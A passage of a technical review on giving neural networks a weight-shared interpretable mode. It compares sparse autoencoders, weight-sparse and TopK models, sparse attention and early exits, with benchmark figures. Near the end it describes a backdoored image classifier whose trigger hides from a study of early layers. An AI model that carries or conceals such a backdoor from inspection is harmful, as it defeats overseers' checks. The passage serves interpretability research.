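| Gemma-2 27B, HellaSwag | 61.0 → 62.7 | 65.3 → 65.5 |

The restricted mode improved in every row, and the standard mode got worse in only one, by 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adaptation doesn't harm general ability. That seems right on the whole, although benchmark scores can miss small changes in loss.

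This result is better than the experiments with rounding would suggest. Networks trained only at low precision did poorly at higher precision, but here the standard mode still performed well even though no training loss was applied to it. This is probably because the adaptation was short, changed few parameters and was trained to match the original model's outputs. An operator could also switch off the adapters together with the autoencoder, which would make the standard mode identical to the original model and the adapters private parameters of the restricted mode.

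The adapters make the restricted pass more faithful but not more readable. An automated score of how understandable the autoencoder's features are barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830, which is unsurprising because the autoencoder itself didn't change. Adaptation brought the restricted pass's activations slightly closer to the original model's. This is reassuring, since the adapters could have learned to reach the same outputs in a different way. However, the improvement was uneven, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

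An autoencoder at one layer explains only that layer, and inserting several at once raises the loss far more. With seven autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation cut the loss from 7.83 nats to 2.78, which lowers the perplexity from about 2,500 to 16. That loss is still higher than the adapted model's 2.45 nats with three autoencoders. The model has 32 layers, so a pass that is readable at every layer would need more than seven autoencoders.

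### Changing the number of active units during training

Two recent lines of work vary how many units are active, though not to make the network readable. Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and, at many points in the network, kept only the largest activations for each image, a share r of the total. Training began with r = 1, and r shrank a little each epoch. When training accuracy fell too far, r returned to 1 and the cycle repeated.

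The ordinary network's best test accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 88.0% both when r fell by 0.01 per epoch and when it fell by 2% per epoch. The 88.0% results came only after r had returned to a fairly high value, so the network was nearly unrestricted when it achieved the gain.

Each figure is the best test result at any point in a single run, which favours the method whose results fluctuate more. The training also left out weight decay and the usual random cropping and flipping of images, and an ordinary network overfits badly without them. The baseline in the layer-skipping experiments reached about 93.6% on the same data set, so standard regularization might provide the same gain as Wang's.

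Mixture-of-experts layers in language models allow a larger test. Each layer contains many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the k with the highest scores. The selection depends on the input, as it does in a pass that keeps the K largest activations.

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that with k fixed at 8, the ninth expert gets no training from a token even if its score is almost equal to the eighth's. They therefore drew k at random for each token and layer, most often 8 and less often a nearby number. When k ranges from 6 to 10, the ninth expert runs for about 35% of tokens and the tenth for about 12%. The average k stays at 8, so training takes about the same computation.

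The models had 1.42 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They were trained on 26 billion tokens, and all of them were then run with 8 experts.

| Experts per token in training | Loss with 8 experts |
|---|---|
| Always 8 | 2.6465 |
| 7 to 9 | 2.6160 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.6085 |
| 5 to 11 | 2.6369 |

The best range of k lowered the loss by 0.038 nats. A wider range helped less, and a much wider one seems to hurt. Part of the 0.038-nat gain may come from randomness in the selection rather than from varying k, since adding noise to the router's scores with k fixed at 8 lowered the loss by 0.021. Dropout inside the experts raised the loss by about the same amount. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from Baidu, reports a small experiment that varied k from 1 to 8. With 8 experts, the loss was 1.969, which is 0.024 nats higher than the 1.945 of a model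 that always used 8.

The ERNIE model's loss rose by only 0.034 nats when it ran two experts instead of eight, but by another 0.172 when it ran only one. The loss was 1.971 with four experts, 2.003 with two and 2.175 with one. These figures are encouraging for an input-dependent restriction, but each expert is itself a network with many neurons, so a pass that runs only one is still far from readable. For a twin, the results suggest varying K slightly around its intended value, which would train units that narrowly miss the selection.

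### One autoencoder for many budgets

There is one case in which sharing weights between many levels of sparsity costs practically nothing. An ordinary autoencoder that keeps the k largest features works best at the k it was trained for. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, instead average the reconstruction error over all budgets up to 128:

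L = (1/128)·Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction from the j largest features. A single pass can compute all 128 reconstructions, because each one adds a single term to the one before. Similarly, adding the eight-unit layer's contributions in order of activation gives scores of 1.5, 2.3, 1.9, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.1, so one running sum gives the score for every budget from one unit to six.

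On activations from Gemma-2 2B, the shared autoencoder matched or beat separate ones trained for 32, 64 and 128 features, and each training step took about 1% longer. By an automated score, its features were about as interpretable at 128 as at 32, whereas ordinary autoencoders scored lower when trained for 128 features than for 32. Computing the error at only every eighth budget worked equally well, but computing it at every 64th made the results noticeably worse at small budgets, much as the networks did poorly at widths or precisions they had not trained at.

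A whole network is harder. The autoencoder's budgets differ only in where a sum stops, and no computation follows that sum. In a network with many layers, each budget needs its own forward pass, so the running sum no longer helps.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on both an ordinary and a readable pass and then compared each pass's loss with that of a standalone baseline. Ferrao and colleagues left out the restricted pass. Wan and colleagues measured both modes but restricted only the last layer of an image classifier.

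At each size, the experiment would need both standalone baselines and twins with several values of λ. The models that Korznikov and colleagues trained with sparse activations could serve as the restricted baselines. All models should train on the same text only once, because so many of the gains above come from repeated training on small data sets. Another ordinary model should train with the same total computation as a twin. The readability tests should compare each twin's standard mode with an ordinary model of equal loss.

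The tests should cover several model sizes, to show whether the harm shrinks as models grow, and several values of λ, to show whether a mild twin does almost no harm. Self-ablation at λ = 0.5 raised the loss by at least 0.12 nats. If the harm is proportional to λ², as it is for small λ in fully trained models, then λ = 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.005 nats. If it is proportional to λ, as it may be when computation is limited, the increase would be about 0.024 nats. Repeated runs of ShellElastic differed by no more than about 0.003 nats, so a few seeds per setting should be enough to tell these two cases apart.

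## What the alternatives to sharing weights cost

A developer who wants an interpretable version of a network could train a separate interpretable model, convert an ordinary model into a more interpretable one, or build only an interpretable model. Sharing weights is worthwhile only if it beats these alternatives on performance, computation or interpretability.

### A separate model with sparse weights

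In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell steadily from 100% to the target, usually during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

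A layer that limits the number of active units still lets each unit read from thousands of others. With sparse weights, few connections remain, and a person can trace them one by one. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that a model with sparse weights also has no interference weights, which are connections that exist only as a side effect of superposition.

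To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did well when they held the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

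A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its interpretability. However, keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was hard, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a problem in November 2026. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

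A small circuit may also be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. The 16-fold reduction therefore shows that a small part of the model is enough for a task, but not necessarily that the full model does the task that way.

### Explaining single weights

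In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a test that doesn't depend on finding circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write short rules describing those places and kept the rule that worked best.

For example, removing one weight from OpenAI's sparse model changed the loss by 0.00042 nats. The rule was that this weight matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those words undid the whole change, while restoring it everywhere else undid none. To pass, a rule must cover at most half the text. Restoring the weight where the rule applies must also undo at least 75% of the change, and restoring it elsewhere must undo at most 25%.

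The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose rule reliably passed on ten more pieces of text. Drori's two models have the same architecture.

| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
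| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing, partly because it widens under the stricter test. The absolute rates are less certain because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Most rules refer to only one or two tokens, so the test misses weights that respond to meaning or to longer stretches of text. A passing rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

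### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

A separate readable model is more useful if it helps explain the dense model that people run. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with bridges, small translators between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained to match it. Each attention or feed-forward step has a bridge before it, with an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back.

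Besides the sparse model's ordinary loss, training penalizes translation errors and uses hybrid passes that run partly through each model. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and feed-forward steps. A hybrid pass might run the first five in the dense model, translate the activations, and run the last three in the sparse model. Training pushes the hybrid pass's final probabilities toward those of the dense model. Other hybrid passes start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. Training uses only passes that switch models once, although there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign eight steps to two models.

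Each model must produce intermediate results that the other can use. This is a stronger requirement than matching final outputs, and sharing weights alone doesn't guarantee it.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. They measured how the channel's activation differed between two versions of a prompt, such as one with a single quotation mark and one with a double. They then multiplied this difference by the channel's row in the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. When a string in the prompt opened with a double quotation mark, this sharply increased the dense model's probability of closing it with a single one.

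The other test used a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. After "return True", which should be followed by a new line, the change made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used hand-picked channels in the same four-layer dense model, so they show that a bridge can carry some useful information but don't show that it explains the dense model in general.

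The dense model keeps its performance and speed because only the sparse model and the bridges need training. But the sparse model still requires a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this by training it only on a narrow set of important cases, such as text involving deception.

### Accuracy gains without sharing

Some of the shared networks described earlier did better than ordinary ones, which might seem to be a reason to share weights. But a twin with its own weights can provide the same kind of gain. Vandersmissen, Deckers and Oramas (2025), in *Improving Neural Network Accuracy by Concurrently Training with a Twin Network*, trained two image classifiers with the same architecture side by side. The loss was

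L = L_A + L_B + α·‖o_A − o_B‖²

Here L_A and L_B are the two networks' ordinary losses, o_A and o_B are their scores for each class, and α sets how strongly the scores must match. Network B was discarded after training, so running network A took no more computation than before.

Training with a twin raised accuracy in all 11 combinations of network and data set, by between 0.23 and 5.51 percentage points. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.0 point for ResNet-50 and 2.0 for a small image transformer. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the largest gain, which came from ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. Making that network four times as wide raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 60.9%, while training it at normal width with a twin raised it to about 64.7%. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained networks, which takes about the same training computation, gave 63.8%.

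This experiment shows that training two networks to agree can improve accuracy even when they share no weights. If a twin that shares its weights with the standard mode improves that mode, a developer should therefore compare it with a separate twin before attributing the gain to the sharing. The experiment doesn't measure the harm from restricting a network to make it readable, because neither network had such a restriction.

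Matching the outputs also made the networks' internal features more similar. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, features in the last block of the paired networks scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for networks trained separately. A separate twin could therefore resemble the standard network internally to some degree even without bridges, though the resemblance might be weaker if only one of them were restricted.

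### Converting a dense model into a sparse one

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, start with dense activations and make them sparse during training. At the end of each restricted layer, the model computes

y = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·TopK(f(x))

where f(x) is the layer's usual output and TopK keeps its 64 largest values. During the first fifth of training, α falls from 1 to 0. The largest values always pass through unchanged, while the rest are multiplied by α. Applied to the original eight-unit layer with two units kept, this rule gives a score of 2.1 at α = 1, 2.2 at α = 0.5 and 2.3 at α = 0.

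The last two layers stay dense. Takahashi and colleagues trained models on about 20 billion tokens of web text, with and without the restriction. The table shows perplexity on held-out text and the increase in loss (in brackets).

| Layers | Width 1,024: dense → sparse | Width 2,048: dense → sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.67 → 16.13 (0.09 nats) | 11.22 → 12.32 (0.09) |
| 16 | 12.67 → 15.25 (0.19) | 9.89 → 11.77 (0.17) |
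| 24 | 11.76 → 14.96 (0.24) | 9.33 → 11.63 (0.22) |

The loss increases more in deeper models, which have more restricted layers. The increase is much smaller if the last layers are kept dense. In the narrower eight-layer model, restricting every layer raised the loss by 0.28 nats, to a perplexity of 19.40, compared with 0.09 nats when the last layers stayed dense. But those dense layers remain hard to interpret.

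In the largest model Takahashi and colleagues tested, the restriction lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice school science questions, from 64.1% to 32.6%. This contradicts their conclusion that it "does not materially degrade language-model performance". The restriction also raises perplexity. Doubling the width offsets that increase, since the wide sparse model with 24 layers has about the same perplexity as the narrow dense one (11.63 and 11.76), but it doesn't restore accuracy on ARC-Easy, where the narrow dense model scores 56.3%.

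Neurons in the sparse models were more specialized than those in the dense models, responding to a narrower range of tokens. Amplifying a neuron associated with work made the model write about engines and power plants, but amplifying one associated with numbers produced mostly a jumble of number words. Labeling a neuron therefore doesn't guarantee useful control over the model's output.

This conversion does not preserve the standard mode. After α reaches 0, a fifth of the way through training, the weights adapt only to sparse activations, and nothing keeps the dense pass working.

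### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, convert finished models with much less damage. In an ordinary attention head, each position in a text can read from every earlier one. Their method gives each of these links, called edges, a gate that is either open or closed. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where q and k are vectors that the head computes from the two positions and σ turns their dot product into a number between 0 and 1. Further training then solves

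minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

The developer chooses the highest acceptable loss, τ. If the loss rises above τ, training puts more weight on prediction, and if it falls below τ, training closes more gates. A twin could similarly minimize the interpretable mode's loss while keeping the standard mode's loss below a limit, so nobody would have to guess a good value of λ.

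| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 nats of the target. According to the abstract, the method can retain the original pretraining loss, but the targets allow increases of 0.02 and 0.04 nats, or about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. The original models also had no additional training, so training the sparse models on more text may have offset some of the increase in loss caused by making them sparse.

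In the sparse models, the circuits that explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. In one copying task, GPT-2's circuit had 9 heads instead of 61. Sparsity also cut the time to trace how features influence one another in GPT-2 from several hours to several minutes per prompt. These results concern only attention, and the feed-forward layers are as hard to read as before.

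Draye and colleagues trained OLMo with low-rank adapters, like those used to adapt Gemma-2 to its sparse autoencoders. The adapters and gates can be removed, so the sparse model could serve as an interpretable mode that shares nearly all its weights with the original, although the paper doesn't present it that way.

### Building only an interpretable model

A developer might also give up the ordinary mode altogether. The sparse models that Korznikov and colleagues trained on simple children's stories help show what this would cost. Across their 35 models, the loss approximately follows

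L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of each feed-forward layer relative to the rest of the model, and K is the number of active units. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for it.

That figure compares two sparse models, and matching a dense model takes more compute. The main sparse model, with 8 of 8,192 units active, has about the same loss as a dense model with only 1,024 units per layer. A plain sparse layer has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, but can then skip most of the outgoing weights, so it needs about four times as much arithmetic as the dense layer. Mixture-of-experts layers could reduce this by first choosing a group of units, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't test that.

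The sparse model was much more readable. A language model given written descriptions of the sparse model's neurons could predict with 86.6% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a new example. Accuracy was 60.5% for the dense model of equal loss and 66.7% for a dense model of equal width, where chance was 50%. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the full model gave to its predicted word.

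Another experiment suggests why readable layers need to be wide. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 units to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense unit ended up combining about 150 sparse ones, many of them unrelated. A dense mode can therefore perform nearly the same function with far fewer units, but those units become polysemantic.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, describes models with a module between the transformer and the output head. The module writes the final activations as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled learned concepts, and a remainder. Since the output head is linear, each token's score splits exactly into contributions from these parts.

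The module's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. With a fixed library of about 33,000 labelled concepts, doubling the transformer's width doubles the module's size but roughly quadruples the size of each transformer layer. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

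Guide Labs compared models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of training computation and concluded that the loss of performance doesn't grow with scale. In the fitted curves, models with the module improve faster than ordinary ones and would eventually overtake them. Guide Labs attributes the difference in slope partly to the smallest models, which spend most of their parameters on concepts they can barely use. This weakens the evidence for the conclusion and makes it hard to estimate how much performance a large model loses by including the module.

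Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but well behind OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. The six models in this comparison used 2 to 16 times as much training computation as Steerling-8B, so interpretability alone can't explain the difference. Nobody trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the interpretability module, which would have directly measured the module's effect on performance.

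The module explains only the last step, and the transformer that detects the concepts is still opaque. About 88% of the total size of the score contributions passes through the module, but this includes the unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs tried removing the remainder, which would have made every score a sum of concepts, but kept it because performance dropped too much.

In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that earlier attempts to build interpretable models had not been competitive. Steerling-8B is competitive with some older models of its size, but it achieves this by making only a small part of the network interpretable. Methods that restrict computation throughout the network still need much more compute or perform noticeably worse.

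### When sharing would still be preferred

The table compares the alternatives with the self-ablating transformer, the closest existing example of a twin. The second column describes the model that people would normally use.

| Method | Change in performance | Computation | Gain in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sparse model with bridges (Gao and colleagues) | None | 100 to 1,000 times that of an equally capable dense model | Circuits 16 times smaller, but in the separate model |
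| Sparse activations (Takahashi and colleagues) | Loss up 0.09 to 0.24 nats | One training run | More specialized neurons |
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Loss up 0.02 to 0.04 nats | Further training of a finished model | 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges |
| Wide, sparse feed-forward layers (Korznikov and colleagues) | None, if eight times as wide | About four times as much in those layers | Neuron descriptions 87% accurate instead of 61% |
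| Shared weights (self-ablation) | Loss up 0.12 to 0.20 nats | Two passes per training step | Up to 62% fewer connections in one circuit |

On these numbers, self-ablation isn't the best choice, though the models differ too much in size and training for a precise ranking. A better shared-weight model would need only one copy of the weights, whereas adding a separate dense model with 8 billion parameters would take up another 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Its standard mode would run at full dense speed, unlike a model that is always sparse. Each unit would also have the same incoming and outgoing weights in both modes, so researchers wouldn't have to learn a translation between the modes to check whether a label from one fits the other.

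Removable adapters offer much the same advantages and leave the standard mode unchanged. A developer who wants an interpretable mode for occasional use should probably try them first. Joint training is more attractive if the restriction requires larger changes than adapters can make. For instance, early exits in image networks did far better when the shared layers could adapt to them.

Joint training is also better than removable adapters for a developer who wants the standard mode itself to become more readable, since the adapters leave that mode as hard to understand as before.

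## Whether understanding one mode explains the other

People who study the interpretable mode to decide whether to trust the standard one need both modes to reach their answers in the same way. Comparing accuracy can't establish this, because two equally accurate modes may not even give the same answers.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

Suppose each mode classifies 1,000 images and gets 900 right. If both give the same wrong labels to the same 100 images, they never disagree. If they fail on the same 100 images but choose different wrong labels, they disagree on 10% of the 1,000. If they fail on separate sets of 100, they disagree on 20%. If their errors are independent, exactly one mode is right on 18% of the images and both are wrong on 1%, so they disagree on 18 to 19%. In general, modes with accuracies a and b disagree on at least |a − b| of the inputs and at most (1 − a) + (1 −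 b), or all of them if that sum exceeds 1.

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which both modes rank the same answer first, regardless of how much probability each gives it. The KL divergence, which was a training penalty for some of the shared networks above, compares the modes' full probability distributions and can also be averaged over inputs.

The two measures can conflict. If the standard mode gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the interpretable mode reverses them, the modes disagree on the top answer, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in the standard mode and 0.60 and 0.40 in the interpretable mode, the modes agree on the top answer, but the divergence is 0.46 nats.

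Both measures are averages, so they can hide a rare kind of input on which the modes always differ. They also don't measure the internal computation. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same ordered list.

### Answers that change after compression

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would increase the number of changed multiple-choice answers by 20 to 40%.

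Accuracy stays steady partly because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. When a model is wrong, its top answer usually has a smaller lead over the runner-up, so a small disturbance is more likely to reverse their order. When Dutta and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B at 4 bits on MMLU, 13.2% of its wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 10% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 50 right answers, but if half of the 100 changed wrong answers become right, it gains 50 and its accuracy stays the same. Average loss can also stay the same while the losses on individual tokens rise and fall. Similarly, ShellElastic's narrower networks often beat the widest one on individual tokens.

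Dropping layers or pruning weights (setting some of them to zero) also produced steadily more flips while accuracy barely changed. These methods remove parts of the computation, so they resemble a twin more than rounding does.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained groups of 30 image classifiers with different amounts of pruning and compared each group's most common label for every ImageNet test image. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Khan and T instead ran the same trained weights at different precisions on 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

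| Comparison | Accuracy | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 and 8 bits (Khan and T) | 49.6% → 49.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 8 and 6 bits (Khan and T) | 49.5% → 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 8 and 4 bits (Khan and T) | 49.5% → 36.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8 and 6 bits (Khan and T) | 67.5% → 67.6% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50, 30% of weights pruned (Hooker and colleagues) | 76.7% → 76.5% | 3.6% |
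| ResNet-50, 90% of weights pruned (Hooker and colleagues) | 76.7% → 72.6% | 10.3% |

Near ties probably explain some of these differences. Rounding the image classifiers to 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the most common label for 4% of the images. The 3.6% for mild pruning therefore shows little about pruning itself, while the 10.3% for heavy pruning is well above 4%.

The images whose labels changed were also often difficult. In a survey, people judged that 44% of them required a choice between closely related categories, compared with 9% of other images, and the unpruned networks classified about 40% of them correctly. This is somewhat reassuring for a twin, since its modes may differ mostly where the standard mode is already unreliable. But heavy pruning affected some categories much more than others. It caused significant shifts in 637 of 1,000 categories, compared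 with 119 for 8-bit rounding. A twin that removes units could similarly be a poor guide to certain subjects even if its average agreement is high.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the top token changed in 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original model's probabilities and the copy's. The median ratio of the two measures was 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret because it grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, while the number of changed tokens grows in direct proportion to the disturbance. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens.

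These figures come from disturbances that affect the outputs much as random noise does, which may not be true of an interpretable restriction. Anyone who can run both modes can count the disagreements directly. Felicio also compared models token by token after the same preceding text, but when each mode writes freely, one different token can change everything that follows. If two modes agree on 98% of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they produce the same 100-token answer only about 13% of the time. In practice disagreements cluster, so the share of identical answers would be higher.

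### Early exits that beat the final layer

A restricted mode can also be right where the full network is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six early exits to a trained image classifier, VGG-16, and trained only the exits. On TinyImageNet, the final layer was right on 59% of images, while at least one of the seven outputs was right on 75%. At least one early exit was therefore right on about two fifths of the images the final layer got wrong.

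This figure overstates the value of any single exit, because it counts an image if any of the six exits was right. The first exit was right and the final layer wrong on about 3% of all images. On 46 of the 10,000 images, the first exit was the only one of the seven outputs that was right. In one of these, it correctly classified a banana from its overall shape, while the final layer relied on the exposed tip and labeled it ice cream.

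Language models show a similar effect. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that when the prompt contained misleading material, stopping early gave better answers than running the full model on most of the data sets tested. Someone who studied only the early layers might therefore correctly explain an answer that later layers replace.

An operator could run both modes and treat disagreement as a warning. Kaya and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the differences between the final layer's probabilities and those of each exit. In their network, disagreement was a better warning of errors than low confidence. Only 5.5% of the final layer's errors had less disagreement than the average right answer, whereas 24% had higher confidence than the average right answer.

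Khan and T found a much smaller benefit from comparing precisions. They scored how well different signals separated wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8-bit model's own uncertainty scored 0.682, and its disagreement with a 6-bit copy scored 0.684. A 3-bit copy, which was close to guessing, disagreed most with the 8-bit model's confident answers, so one measure of disagreement fell to 0.410, worse than chance. Disagreement with a twin that performs very poorly could be equally misleading.

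### Simplified models on new data

High agreement on familiar inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested this with small transformers that learned to close nested brackets of 20 types. The training strings had up to ten levels of nesting. The researchers scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets.

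An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and compares it with key vectors for earlier ones to decide where to read. The researchers simplified this step in the second layer in three ways, without retraining the model:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- They grouped the keys and queries from those strings into clusters and replaced each vector with the nearest cluster's centre.
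- They put all the attention on the single best match.

The simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training when it kept only four directions. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The original was about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. A version with eight directions did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Putting all the attention on one position gave slightly better results than the original on deeper strings.

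The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar strings. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have had no reason to suspect that the original could do more.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The effects were largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. For one head that seems to copy such words, agreement was 75% in Java but as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code produced no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always cause one.

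Training both modes together might narrow the gap, because it can strengthen the features the restricted pass relies on. *MatFormer* reports that its smaller networks were up to 11.5% more consistent with the largest one than separately trained networks. Felicio's comparison includes one family of models trained with rounding. Compared with models rounded after training, these had 29 to 57% as much KL divergence from the original models and changed 55 to 77% as many top tokens.

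Neither result shows whether training narrows the additional gap on unfamiliar data, and there is reason to doubt that it does. If a feature matters only on inputs unlike those in training, leaving it out doesn't raise the interpretable mode's training loss, so the joint loss doesn't push that mode to keep it.

### The computation that the twin discards

The main objection to using the interpretable mode to explain the standard mode is that it can't explain the standard mode's advantage, which is the reason for running that mode at all. Because the two modes share weights, if the standard mode's loss is 0.1 nats lower, the whole difference comes from computation that the restriction removes or changes. The joint loss doesn't prevent this, because its standard term trains every unit to improve the full pass, including the units that the interpretable mode drops.

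Kaya and colleagues describe a network in which the layers after an early exit were dangerous. The network had a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that an attacker plants during training. It was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but labelled 98% of images with a small white square in one corner as dogs. The fourth of six early exits still classified 87% of the images with the square correctly, compared with 12% for the final layer. Someone who studied only the computation up to that exit would probably have missed the backdoor, and comparing the two outputs on ordinary images wouldn't have revealed it either. The researchers added the exits after the backdoor was in place, so the experiment doesn't show where a backdoor would arise under joint training.

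Discarded features can matter even when a network has only one mode. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger values getting much larger weights. SoLU therefore preserves a large value in one neuron and shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (4, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). SoLU was meant to reduce superposition by pushing each feature into its own neuron.

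SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a normalization step after it, which brought performance to within about 0.01 nats of ordinary models in most cases. In a blinded comparison of models with up to 40 layers, people found a plausible meaning within a minute or two for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. At the largest size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 42% versus 33%.

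The normalization step seems to have restored performance partly by letting the suppressed features back through. It divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges a pattern that SoLU has made small. For instance, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). Normalization then turns both into about (1, −1, 1, −1). Before normalization, the second pattern looks about five times weaker than the first, but the next layer receives both at about the same strength.

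One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among about 1,000 examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before. The check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues warned that the hidden features could give people a false sense of understanding the whole layer. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

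In SoLU models, suppressed features could affect the output only by getting past the activation function. A twin's standard mode has no such restriction, so features can remain in the units that the interpretable mode ignores.

### Ways to tie the modes together

The simplest way to reduce disagreement between the modes is to add a multiple of the KL divergence between their outputs to the joint loss. R-Drop uses a similar penalty between two passes with different random dropout masks. A strong enough penalty could make the modes agree on the training data, but the standard mode would then perform no better there than the interpretable one. In practice, a developer would have to choose how much disagreement to accept and find out which inputs it occurs on.

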